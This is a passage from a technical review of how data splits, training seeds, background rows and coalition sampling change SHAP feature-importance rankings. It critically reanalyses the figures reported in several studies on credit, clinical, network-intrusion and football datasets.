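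For a map of country effects, they explained the random forest's predictions for every held-out shipment instead, then averaged each country's SHAP value over the shipments sent there. The ten averages they report, such as −0.27 for Zambia, had standard deviations below 0.02 across 20 splits. Most of these countries had well over 100 shipments.

Measuring how the choice of explained rows affects the ranking takes little compute because it requires no retraining. An analyst can store the SHAP values of all available rows and recompute the ranking on random subsets.

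### Explaining training rows or held-out rows

Explaining the training rows reduces the sampling error, since there are more of them and they overlap more between splits. In the 72-sample example, an average over the training rows varies about a quarter as much as one over the held-out rows. But the model has been fit to the training rows, including their noise. Suppose a tree uses an irrelevant feature to isolate one unusual patient and changes that patient's prediction from 0 to 1. The feature can get a large SHAP value for this patient, which raises its importance in the training set. If no held-out patient falls into the same branch, the feature's importance in the held-out set will be much lower.

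Neuhof and Benjamini prefer to explain rows that are independent of the training data. Even on held-out rows, though, global SHAP importance measures how strongly the model responds to a feature, not whether the feature makes predictions more accurate, because it doesn't use the true outcomes.

Cross-validation is a compromise for small datasets. With five folds, each row is held out once, so an analyst can explain all 72 rows, each with a model that did not train on it, and every repetition averages over the same rows. The result describes five models instead of one, so it is better for studying the training procedure than for explaining a particular deployed model.

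### The breast cancer experiments

Caraker and colleagues tried to separate some of these effects on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 rows. In the experiments described earlier, 162 of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10% when both the split and the training seed changed, compared with 102 when only the seed changed. They attribute about 63% of the instability to the model and the rest to the changing test set.

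Changes in the training rows could account for much of that remainder. With 20% of the data held out, about 91 of the 455 training rows differ between two random splits. The split size may also have changed. The paper lists 200 explained test rows for the main experiment, but a 20% holdout has only 114.

The 63% figure is also a ratio of counts. If the gaps between features were evenly spread, the number of unstable pairs would be proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so a ratio of 0.63 would correspond to $0.63^2$, or about 40%, of the variance. The real gaps are unlikely to be so evenly spread, so this only illustrates how far the two figures can differ.

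The two counts also seem to use different definitions of a flip. The highest flip rate was 0.500 in the first experiment and 0.51 in the second. With 50 models, 0.500 is the largest possible share of models that reverse the majority order of two features, and 0.510 is the largest possible share of model pairs that order them differently. If the definitions did differ in this way, a feature pair counted as unstable in the first experiment when at least six of the 50 models reversed the majority order, but in the second when only three did. Applying the first experiment's stricter rule to both could lower the second count of 102 and the share attributed to the model, but not raise them.

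In a companion experiment, Caraker and colleagues isolated the effect of the training rows. They fixed the training seed, turned off XGBoost's internal row sampling and trained 50 models on different random 80% subsamples. For comparison, they trained 50 models on identical data with the internal sampling turned on.

| What varied | Unstable pairs | Highest flip rate | Mean Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
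| Training rows | 45 | 0.509 | 0.459 |
| XGBoost's internal sampling | 67 | 0.470 | 0.393 |

They conclude that changing the data causes "comparable or greater instability", but only the highest flip rate was greater than when the random seed changed. Changing the training rows produced fewer unstable pairs and slightly more agreement between rankings.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile. A Kendall correlation of 0.459 over 435 pairs means that two models order about 118 pairs differently on average. But if 45 pairs have flip rates of at most 0.509 and the other 390 have rates of at most 0.10, the average is at most 62. Unless many features were tied, the counts and correlations must cover different sets of pairs. Two similar experiments on identical training data also gave quite different counts, 102 and 67.

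The companion experiment is still good evidence that changing the training rows alone can reorder features, because nothing else varied. It doesn't show whether this effect is larger or smaller than the training seed's, and neither experiment measured the effect of the test set separately.

### Where rankings held

Rankings changed less in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, which used LightGBM, another form of boosted trees. The Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 reported earlier come from five-fold cross-validation. Any two training sets shared 75% of their rows, and the held-out sets shared none. The study refitted its imputation of missing values and clipping of extreme values in each fold, so the correlations also reflect variation from preprocessing.

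The datasets were large, with about 4,500 to 50,000 network connections in each held-out fold. But the ranking was most stable on the smallest dataset, with 22,544 connections and a correlation of 0.94, and least stable on one with 200,000, at 0.84, so the number of rows only partly explains stability. Even with 250,000 connections, the ranks of the proposed entropy features had an average standard deviation of about nine places among 90 features. The study attributes such changes to several entropy features using the same packet statistics, which means they can swap ranks.

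Random folds are also an easy test for this kind of data, because connections from the same attack campaign can end up in both the training and the held-out rows. On one dataset, LightGBM detected 99.8% of attacks under random folds, but only 8% when trained on Monday to Thursday and tested on Friday. The rank correlations measure how similar the rankings are across repeated samples of the same traffic, and the ranking could change much more in a model trained on another week.

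In a second, clinical example, *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, Kang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied 480 hospital patients with shingles, of whom 112 developed postherpetic neuralgia, a nerve pain that persists after the rash has healed. They used an XGBoost model with eight predictors and recalculated the SHAP importances across 100 random splits. The median coefficient of variation was 2.6%, and they describe the ranking as highly consistent. Age ranked first, with 33.7% of the total importance and a coefficient of variation of 2.1%.

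Variation this small suggests that each average covered many patients. If each split had held out a fifth of the 480 patients and only those were averaged, sampling error alone would exceed 2.6% unless a feature's absolute SHAP values varied between patients by less than about 30% of their mean. Averaging over the training patients, or over all 480, would make such a low figure more likely.

The 100 splits also all used the same eight predictors, which Kang and colleagues had chosen from 29 candidates using the training part of a single 70/30 split. When they repeated the selection on other random partitions, age and serum albumin were chosen at least 91% of the time. The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, a marker of inflammation that ranked second by SHAP, had moderate to low selection stability, as did three other predictors. Its importance was stable once it was in the model, but selection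 on a different split might have excluded it.

How they handled missing data also changed the ranking. They filled in missing values before splitting the data, so the 100 splits did not include variation from that step. When they used only the 415 patients with complete data, the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio fell from second to fourth and albumin rose from fourth to second.

The same choice had a very large effect on predictive performance. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops the condition a higher risk than one who doesn't. It was 0.919 with imputed data and 0.657 with complete cases. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to selection bias, because patients without lasting pain were more likely to have missing values. But the 65 patients with missing values appear in only 21% of the comparisons that make up the AUC, and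 getting all of those comparisons right would raise the AUC only to about 0.73. The model would have to predict much better for the other 415 patients to account for the rest of the increase. Information leaking from the test rows into training could produce that improvement, and it would also make the SHAP ranking less trustworthy, however stable it is.

### Sample size and number of features

Adding rows reduces the noise in each feature's estimated importance without systematically shrinking the gaps between features. If the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, quadrupling the number of rows doubles the ratio of gap to noise. If two features are equally important, their order is random at any sample size.

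More features usually mean smaller gaps between neighbouring importances. Suppose importances are evenly spaced between 0 and 0.30, and the difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs. With eight features, a given pair of neighbours swaps order in about 2% of runs. With 30 features, it swaps in about 30% of runs, and getting back to 2% would take about 17 times as many rows. This partly explains why rankings of eight preselected clinical predictors can look so stable. Rankings from gene-expression data are likely to be less stable, because the data combines thousands of features with very few rows.

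Caraker and colleagues searched 77 public datasets for correlated pairs of features with a flip rate above 10%. They found at least one such pair in 35% of the datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 93% of those with 20 or more. They varied the training seed and explained a fixed set of rows, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of splits specifically. Datasets with more features also have many more chances to contain an unstable pair, since 10 features form 45 pairs and 100 features form 4,950.

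The share of pairs that are unstable is a fairer comparison, and it doesn't rise clearly with the number of features. Caraker and colleagues report the counts for 11 datasets, including these:

| Dataset | Features | Unstable pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 1 of 28 | 4% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 15 of 45 | 33% |
| Adult Income | 14 | 10 of 91 | 11% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 168 of 435 | 39% |
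| Ames Housing | 76 | 643 of 2,850 | 23% |
| Communities & Crime | 126 | 2,975 of 7,875 | 38% |

California Housing and Adult Income have the lowest shares in the table. Their standard versions also have by far the most rows, about 20,000 and 49,000, which fits the expected effect of sample size. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A dataset can contain less information than its total number of rows suggests. In a simulation with two groups of five correlated features, Caraker and colleagues found that 7 of 20 feature pairs were unstable when the two outcome classes were equally common. When one class was five times as common as the other, all 20 were unstable. They suggest that a small minority class constrains the model less, so more ways of using the features fit the data about equally well. If so, the stability of the ranking in the shingles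 study may depend more on the number of patients who developed lasting pain (112) than on the total number of patients (480).

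## How the training seed changes the ranking

If only the training seed changes, while the split, the explained rows and the background data stay fixed, the effect on the ranking depends on the kind of model. A neural network can reach a different solution with every seed, a random forest averages away much of the randomness, and boosted trees may not change with the seed at all.

### Neural networks

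The seed sets a network's initial weights, batch order and dropout.

In the earlier example with two identical columns, gradient descent never changed the difference between the two weights, so a start at (0.5, −0.5) ended at (2, 1). Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, gradually removes the effect of the starting point. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, the difference falls from 1 to 0.37 after 10,000 steps, and the weights end near (1.7, 1.3). Feature $a$ still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. With much longer training, the two weights become practically equal whatever the seed.

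Dropout applied to the inputs has two opposing effects. When it switches off $a$ but not $b$, only $b$'s weight changes, which adds noise to the difference between the two weights. But a model that relies on one column makes large errors whenever that column is dropped, so dropout also pushes the weights towards equality. Batch order matters only if the columns differ in some rows. Batches containing those rows change the two weights by different amounts, and the seed determines when training reaches them.

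These examples use a linear model. A network with hidden layers can have many separate solutions with similar errors, and longer training doesn't necessarily lead different seeds to the same one. The training problems for ridge regression and support vector machines (SVMs) each have a single best set of predictions, which a solver should reach from any seed if it runs long enough.

An early study from Durham University found a contrast of this kind. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, kept the splits fixed and retrained image classifiers with different seeds, training orders and dropout rates. To compare two models, they trained a logistic regression to recognise which of the two a set of SHAP values came from. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the two models is

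$$C=1-2\,|M-0.5|,$$

which is 1 if the logistic regression can only guess and 0 if it is always right. Networks that detected edema in chest X-rays had an average consistency of 0.33, so the logistic regression picked the right network about 83% of the time. An SVM scored 0.94.

The SVM classified handwritten digits, though, not X-rays. Neural networks trained on the same digits scored between 0 and 0.22, so the difference between the SVM and the neural networks is even larger when both use the same data. But the measure doesn't reliably show whether rankings agree. If one network always gives a feature a SHAP value of 0.30 and another always gives it 0.31, the logistic regression can separate them perfectly. Their consistency is then 0, even if both networks rank every feature in the same order. This is more likely with images because they contain many pixels, and any one of them could be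 enough to distinguish the networks.

Later studies compared the rankings directly and separated the effects of training and explanation. Unlike Watson and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues varied the explainer's seed on its own. They found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer's seed on smaller datasets, and less on larger ones.

### Random forests

A random forest's seed controls how it samples rows and features. By default, scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* grows 100 trees, draws a bootstrap sample of the rows for each tree, and considers about $\sqrt d$ randomly chosen features out of $d$ at each node.

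At each node, the forest chooses from five candidates drawn at random from the 30 features. When feature $a$ is one of them, a similar feature $b$ is also a candidate only 14% of the time. The two rarely compete directly, so the forest uses both.

Averaging over trees also reduces the noise. A forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so its SHAP values are the averages of the trees' SHAP values. For fixed training data, the trees are independent draws from the same process, so the noise caused by the seed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trees. Suppose the difference between two features' SHAP values for one prediction has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.20 across trees. With 100 trees, the standard deviation for the whole forest is 0.02, and a new seed reverses the average order 16% of the time. With 400 trees, the standard deviation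 is 0.01, and the order reverses 2.3% of the time.

Averaging the SHAP values of ten forests gives the same result as training one forest with ten times as many trees. Neither approach helps to rank two features that are equally important.

Forests of ordinary size can still rank features differently with different seeds. Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2025) trained forests on several datasets with seeds 42 and 43 (*Stabilizing machine learning for reproducible and explainable results*). On a breast cancer dataset with an 80/20 split, cell size ranked first with both seeds, but the next four features differed significantly. On a diabetes dataset, the two seeds gave the same ranking with an 80/20 split but different rankings with ten-fold cross-validation.

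Accuracy on the diabetes data rose from 91.4% with seed 42 to 97.1% with seed 43. This is a difference of only four correct predictions, 64 versus 68 out of 70 test rows (a fifth of the 351), though Vos and colleagues describe it as a strong effect.

They then repeated the training up to 400 times per person with a new seed each time, always leaving that person out of the training data. They recorded the leading features whenever the forest predicted the person's outcome correctly, and ranked the features across all these trials. The combined ranking settled within 256 trials on the breast cancer data and within 400 on the diabetes data.

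These results are only indirect evidence about SHAP. Vos and colleagues found in initial tests that SHAP was sensitive to the seed, but they switched to the forest's built-in importance measure, partly because SHAP took longer to compute. The usual built-in measure is how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled, and the shuffling adds its own randomness. Caraker and colleagues compared a similar shuffling measure with TreeSHAP on boosted trees for the Wisconsin breast cancer data. With shuffling, 91% of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 41% for TreeSHAP.

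The importance method also affects how much the feature ranking for a single prediction changes with the seed. *Local MDI+* (2025) trained five random forests per dataset with different seeds and counted how many distinct features appeared among the most important ones for each row. The top features varied between forests, but they varied least with the paper's own method, LMDI+.

### Boosted trees and their default settings

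If every tree in a boosted model can use all rows and all features, training needs no random numbers. Caraker and colleagues turned off row and column sampling in XGBoost, trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds, and got identical rankings.

With sampling turned on, the seed can change which of two similar features a tree uses. If each tree gets a random 80% of 30 features, about a third of the trees will have only one of the two. A feature used in early trees can also keep an advantage, because later trees are fitted to the errors that remain.

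The default settings therefore matter, and papers sometimes misstate them. Caraker and colleagues give 0.8 as XGBoost's default for `subsample`, the share of rows used for each tree. XGBoost's documentation lists 1 as the default for `subsample` and for the three column-sampling settings. According to LightGBM's documentation, ordinary row sampling works only if the sampled fraction is below 1 and a separate frequency setting is above zero. An older copy of that documentation lists 1.0 as the default fraction for both rows and features.

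| Model | Rows used by each tree | Features available | Random sampling by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn random forest | Bootstrap sample | About $\sqrt d$ at each branching | Yes |
| XGBoost trees | All | All | No |
| LightGBM trees | All | All | No |

A stability check that changes only the seed is meaningless if the seed doesn't affect training. Caraker and colleagues publish a short script that trains 25 XGBoost models, changing only the seed, and flags pairs of features whose order is uncertain. The script leaves the sampling settings at their defaults, so it trains the same model 25 times. The standard deviation across models is zero, and the script flags nothing, however fragile the ranking is.

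A ranking that is identical across seeds may still change when the data changes. When Caraker and colleagues changed only the training rows, as described earlier, 45 feature pairs were still unstable.

XGBoost's linear booster, which the developers are phasing out, is an exception to the library's determinism. By default, it uses a parallel algorithm that gives a different solution on each run, even when the seed is fixed.

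Other settings may affect how much the seed matters. Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost on eight datasets and looked for pairs of correlated features that changed order in more than 10% of models. They found at least one such pair in five datasets with 50 trees of depth 4, in four with 100 trees of depth 8, and in six with 200 trees of depth 2 and a higher learning rate. With so few datasets, these differences could easily be due to chance.

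### Why the middle of a ranking moves most

The clearest example of the seed's effect on boosted trees is a study of credit-card defaults by Lin and Wang (2025), *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*. They trained 100 XGBoost models on data from 30,000 accounts in Taiwan, using 79 features and changing only the seed. Each tree used 80% of the rows and 80% of the features. Lin and Wang call this configuration "default", but XGBoost's own defaults use every row and feature, so rerunning the study with them would produce 100 identical models.

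The 100 models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. This narrow range suggests that they all used the same split. If each model had been tested on a different random fifth of the accounts, sampling error alone would have spread the AUCs over a range of about 0.035, which is five times as wide.

Kendall's $W$ was 0.98 for the full ranking and 0.93 for the five features with the best average ranks. For six features in the middle of the ranking, it was only 0.34. One of these, an indicator that the customer used revolving credit in August, held 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st.

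The gaps between importances can explain this contrast. Middling features can have importances that are closer together, so they can move much further in the ranking even if their SHAP values are no noisier. Suppose the difference between any two importances has a standard deviation of 0.002 across seeds. If the leading features are 0.01 apart, the gap is five standard deviations and neighbours almost never swap. If the middling features are only 0.0005 apart, the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation and one run reverses two neighbours 40% of the time. A middling feature whose importance changes by 0.005 can also pass ten others, while the same change at the top might not affect the ranking.

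Lin and Wang give a compatible explanation based on how the trees grow. Dominant features tend to appear in early branchings whatever the seed. Later branchings could use any of several features of moderate strength, and a small change can alter which of them a tree uses.

The $W$ of 0.34 isn't typical of the middle of the ranking, though. Lin and Wang chose those six features because their ranks varied the most across the 100 models, so a low $W$ was almost guaranteed.

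The 0.93 figure also overstates how stable the top five were. The table shows in how many of the 100 models each feature held each rank.

| Feature | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th to 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment two months late in September | 4 | 93 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September bill | 0 | 0 | 56 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Amount paid in September | 0 | 0 | 29 | 49 | 17 | 5 |
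| Amount paid in August | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 46 | 49 |

The top two features swapped order in 4 models, which corresponds to a gap-to-noise ratio of about 1.8. The September bill and the amount paid in September reversed their average order in about 30 models, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.5. The amount paid in August was outside the top five in 49 models, so about half of the models had a different top-five set. The $W$ of 0.93 does not reflect this because it measures only the order of the five features relative to one another, which stays the same if a sixth feature overtakes one of them.

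Lin and Wang also found that the least important features had very stable ranks. An indicator for a payment eight months late in April came last in all 100 models. Ties may explain this stability. Few customers are that late, so the trees may never have used this feature or others like it. Their importances would then all be zero, and a sorting routine that leaves ties in column order would put them in the same places every time. If so, a reader couldn't use the stable ranks to judge which of these features matters more.

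US rules require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Lin and Wang advise caution about citing features of middling importance, since another seed could produce a different explanation.

### Neural networks and tree models compared

On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that feature rankings were much less stable for neural networks than for XGBoost. Across 20 small networks, 380 of the 435 feature pairs (87%) had a flip rate above 10%, compared with 162 pairs (37%) across 50 XGBoost models.

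Caraker and colleagues also changed the explainer between the two experiments, using Kernel SHAP, which samples at random, for the networks and TreeSHAP, which doesn't, for the boosted trees. But when they explained a single fixed network repeatedly, far fewer pairs were unstable, so the explainer is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

The split also changed with the seed in the XGBoost experiment. It may have changed in the network experiment too, since that was the paper's general set-up. With the split fixed, the XGBoost figure was only 23%, so the changing split doesn't explain why XGBoost looked more stable. But a changing split may have inflated the figure for the networks.

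Counting pairs above a threshold also does not show how unstable each pair is. The networks' average flip rate was 0.28, so two networks ordered at least 122 of the 435 pairs differently on average. For two XGBoost models, the figure was 36.6 pairs.

The most strongly correlated features don't explain the networks' extra instability. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 40% in the networks and 48% in XGBoost. Both rates are close to the 50% expected from random ordering, so the extra instability must come from pairs that XGBoost orders more consistently. Caraker and colleagues suggest that networks are probably less stable because they have more near-equivalent solutions and spread the signal more diffusely across their hidden units.

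A seed can also change the ranking by producing a worse network. In the freight study, where a small neural network had the least stable top five, Balfaqih and Arief gave all models the same splits for each seed. The test accuracy of a network with two hidden neurons had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for every other trained model. They attribute this to training that occasionally ended in a poor solution. Checking the accuracy of each run helps distinguish rank changes among equally good models from those caused by a poorly trained one.

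Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* that the same networks can have stable rankings on one dataset and unstable rankings on another. They trained the networks on about 4,300 matches from the top five European leagues to predict goal difference from 17 match statistics, such as passes, tackles and shots on target. They then explained the predictions for held-out elite matches and for 17 matches played by a university team in Taiwan. They repeated this with five seeds and calculated the average Spearman correlation between the resulting rankings.

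| Model | Elite matches | University matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Neural network | 0.909 | 0.231 |

The seed had little effect on accuracy. The average error on elite matches was 1.18 goals for the network and 1.20 for the forest, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.01 or less. For XGBoost and a support vector model, the reported standard deviation was 0.000. This implies that the split was fixed, because different test matches would have changed their errors. It is also consistent with XGBoost running without random sampling.

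For the university matches, networks trained with different seeds gave feature rankings that were close to unrelated. Correlations between individual pairs of seeds ranged from about 0 to 0.49. For random rankings of 17 features, the correlations would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.25.

The instability is better evidence of how neural networks behave on unfamiliar data than of how university football works. The forest's ranking was almost perfectly stable on the same 17 matches, and the models never used the university results in training or testing. Tsai and colleagues instead interpret the instability as a sign that university football may lack a settled ranking of the factors that decide matches.

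One likely reason is that the two kinds of model extrapolate differently. If a university team makes fewer passes than any team in the training data, a decision tree puts the match in the same branch as the lowest pass counts from training. A neural network extends its fitted function beyond the training data, where networks that make similar predictions for elite matches can make different ones. Tsai and colleagues also found that importance was more evenly spread across the features in the university matches, which would shrink the gaps between features and make flips in the ranking more common.

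The seed also determined which elite training matches served as the networks' background data, while TreeSHAP needed no such random choice for the forest. Some of the networks' instability could therefore come from the explanation instead of the training. However, both sets of matches had the same background within each seed, and the networks' rankings for elite matches still had an average correlation of 0.909. Explaining each network again with several backgrounds would show how much of the drop to 0.231 the background caused.

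## Random sampling inside the SHAP calculation

SHAP values can change from one calculation to the next even when the model and row stay the same. The algorithm may draw different background rows to fill in absent features, or evaluate different coalitions (sets of features treated as known).

### Background rows

The value function averages the model's output over the background rows, and a SHAP value is a weighted sum of these averages. The SHAP value for a background set $E$ is therefore the average of the values each background row would give on its own:

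$$\phi_i(x;E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x^b\in E}\phi_i(x;x^b).$$

The noise from sampling background rows shrinks as the number of rows grows, like the error of any sample average. Suppose the difference between two features' positive SHAP values has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.40 across single background rows. With 100 rows, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.04, and a calculation reverses the features' average order 23% of the time. With 1,600 rows, it falls to 0.01, and the order reverses about once in 700 calculations.

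In an early study, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained one neural network to predict hospital deaths from 21 measurements. They then explained its predictions for 13,476 intensive-care admissions using 100 random background datasets of each size tested. They used Deep SHAP, which doesn't sample coalitions, so only the background changed. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of a typical measurement's absolute SHAP values by a factor of about 13, slightly more than the expected factor of ten.

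Yuan and colleagues compared the global rankings by splitting each into quarters and scoring how many pairs of neighbouring features two rankings shared. Under their formula, a single shared pair gives a quarter a score of about 0.7. With 100 background rows, the second quarter averaged 0.27, so most comparisons found no shared pair there, while the bottom quarter averaged 0.62. With 1,000 rows, the second quarter's average rose to 0.48 and the bottom quarter's to 0.82. As in the credit-default study, the middle of the ranking was the least stable part.

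Averaging over thousands of rows cancels only part of this noise, because all the rows share the same background. In a linear model, if the background mean of a feature with weight $w$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, the feature's absolute SHAP value falls by $|w|\delta$ for rows above the mean and rises by the same amount for rows below it. If 60% of the rows are below the mean and 40% are above, the feature's global importance rises by only $0.2|w|\delta$. Rankings for single predictions should therefore usually be more sensitive to the background than global rankings.

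*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, found very similar global rankings with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows. However, it calculated them over ten random splits. If it averaged the importances across those splits, the averaging would have removed much of the noise that sampling the background rows adds to a single run.

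### Coalitions

When features interact, Kernel SHAP's regression can't fit every coalition perfectly, so the SHAP values it estimates depend on which coalitions the algorithm drew. Without interactions, the fit is perfect and any sufficiently varied sample gives the same values.

A simpler sampling method shows how this can change a ranking. Suppose the output is 1 when features $a$ and $b$ are both present, plus 0.45 when $c$ is present. The exact SHAP values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. An algorithm that adds the features in random orders credits the full 1 to whichever of $a$ and $b$ comes later. With ten orders, $a$ ranks below $c$ if it comes later than $b$ in four or fewer of them, which happens 38% of the time. With 100 orders, $a$ ranks below $c$ 14% of the time. Permutation SHAP's reverse passes remove this error because the interaction involves only two features.

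With few features, the algorithm can include every coalition instead of sampling them. This leaves no coalition-sampling uncertainty (Aanes, 2026, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*). The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values for the given background data by default when there are up to eight features. According to its documentation, SHAP defaults to 2,048 model evaluations plus two per feature, which is enough for every coalition of up to 11 features.

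With more features, Kernel SHAP starts with the smallest and largest coalitions, which have the greatest weight in the regression, and samples from the rest. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) work through a case with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions. The algorithm evaluates all 30 coalitions with one feature present or one absent, then all 210 with two present or two absent. It draws the remaining 960 at random from the other 32,526, so two runs can use very different samples.

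### What TreeSHAP avoids

TreeSHAP has no coalition noise because it calculates the contributions of all coalitions from the tree. Its values can still depend on a random background sample, because the default setting uses background rows if the analyst supplies them, and SHAP's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random rows. The values are exact for those rows, but another random sample can give different values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes that this version of TreeSHAP needs a fair number of background rows to be accurate for the wider population, and becomes slow even with moderately large backgrounds.

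If the analyst supplies no background, the default switches to the path-dependent version. This removes the noise from sampling a background but changes the quantity being calculated. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that make identical predictions, yet the same feature gets a positive path-dependent value in one and a negative value in the other. This happens because the training-row counts stored in a tree depend on the order of its branchings. Retraining could therefore change these SHAP values even if the new tree made the same predictions.

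### The explanation-multiplicity study

Hwang and colleagues use the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases where repeating the same analysis gives substantively different explanations of one prediction. They used four datasets and tested a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks, one of them a transformer designed for tabular data. Each explanation used 100 background rows.

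One study varied the training seed and the explainer seed one at a time. The explainer seed selects the background rows. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations for each explained row.

To judge the size of the disagreement, they also built two random reference models. For Euclidean distance, the reference spreads a total importance of 0.4 randomly over the features, with the top third expected to receive 60% to 80%. For rankings, the reference starts from one common order and perturbs it twice. An order with $t$ reversed pairs has a probability proportional to $q^t$, where $q$ is 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. In both cases, the threshold is the lowest reference distance over the range of settings.

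Euclidean distances exceeded their threshold in about 0% of comparisons for every dataset and model, but rankings changed far more often. The table gives the results of using Kernel SHAP with random backgrounds to explain the transformer.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with different top-3 sets | Pairs with different top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
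| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |

Hwang and colleagues correctly conclude that Euclidean distance can hide instability, but the Jaccard threshold is also easier to exceed than the Euclidean one. Replacing one feature in a top-3 set gives a Jaccard distance (one minus the similarity) of 0.5, which is above the threshold, so every change of membership counts. For Give Me Some Credit, their formula puts the Euclidean threshold at about 0.125. If two features with SHAP values of 0.06 and 0.05 exchange values, the distance is only 0.014. The 0% figure means that runs never differed as much as two random allocations of importance, so feature rankings could still have changed considerably.

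Retraining generally mattered more than the explainer seed on the two small datasets and less on the two large ones. One likely reason is that more training data makes the model more consistent, while the background stays at 100 rows. The table fits this explanation, since explainer noise changed the top-3 set less often on ACS Income than on either small dataset. Overlap between backgrounds also slightly reduces explainer noise on the small datasets. Two random sets of 100 share about 32 rows when drawn from the 313 training rows of the diabetes data, and almost none when drawn from 36,000.

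On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, even the top of the ranking was unusually unstable. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the dataset's features have small SHAP values that lie close together, although they didn't measure the gaps within individual predictions. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations than confident ones, but on this dataset the reverse was sometimes true.

The paper's opening example is much more extreme than the typical case. The transformer gives one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but two of the five runs share no top-3 feature, and the credit amount ranks anywhere from first to sixth. The reference model produced this much disagreement in only 0.2% of simulations. For the median applicant, three features each made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

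The study's main limitation is that, as noted earlier, it did not fully control coalition sampling. This matters mostly for German Credit, the only one of the four datasets with too many features for the budget to cover every coalition. When every run on that dataset used all 790 training rows as background, the top-3 set still differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks, apart from those using K-means summaries. Coalition sampling probably caused these differences, since the backgrounds were identical.

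In a further test on heart-arrhythmia data with 278 features, the budget of 1,024 coalitions could cover all 556 with exactly one feature present or absent, but less than 1% of the 77,006 with exactly two present or absent. Kernel SHAP kept ten features per explanation and set the others to zero. Two runs on the same network typically shared only about five of the ten, and their top-3 sets differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons. Background sampling also contributed to these differences.

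### The breast cancer control

Caraker and colleagues found much less explainer noise in their breast cancer data. They trained one small neural network and ran Kernel SHAP 20 times, each time with a different random background. The table compares the results with those for the retrained networks in the previous section.

| What varied | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background draw, 50 rows | 47 of 435 (11%) | 0.03 |
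| Background draw, 200 rows | 18 of 435 (4%) | 0.02 |
| Network | 380 of 435 (87%) | 0.28 |

The drop from 47 to 18 unstable pairs is about what a reduction in background noise alone would produce. If the background rows came from a training set of about 455, a sample of 200 would include nearly half of it, and the noise would fall by a factor of 2.5, close to the 2.6 by which the number of unstable pairs fell. Coalition sampling must therefore have played only a small part, even though 30 features have over a billion coalitions.

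Caraker and colleagues conclude that model instability is about eight times as large as Kernel SHAP noise. The exact ratio is doubtful because the split may have changed, as discussed earlier, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The result is compatible with the multiplicity study. The breast cancer dataset has only 569 rows, so retraining should matter more than the explainer. The result also concerns global rankings, where background errors partly cancel, while Hwang and colleagues ranked features within single predictions. For this network, quadrupling the background would quadruple the computation and barely improve the agreement between retrained models. The extra computation would be more worthwhile on a dataset like Give Me Some Credit.

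### Larger or summarised backgrounds

For the transformer on Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of comparisons with different top-3 sets from 49% to 19%. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, so explanations that took 24 hours with 100 rows would take about 16 days with 1,600. Yuan and colleagues recommend timing a pilot with 100 rows to see how large a background is feasible.

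Choosing the rows more carefully has mixed results. Hwang and colleagues tried "compress then explain", which selects a small set of rows intended to closely represent the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the top feature from 43% to 32% of comparisons. On the two small datasets, disagreement was slightly higher than with random rows.

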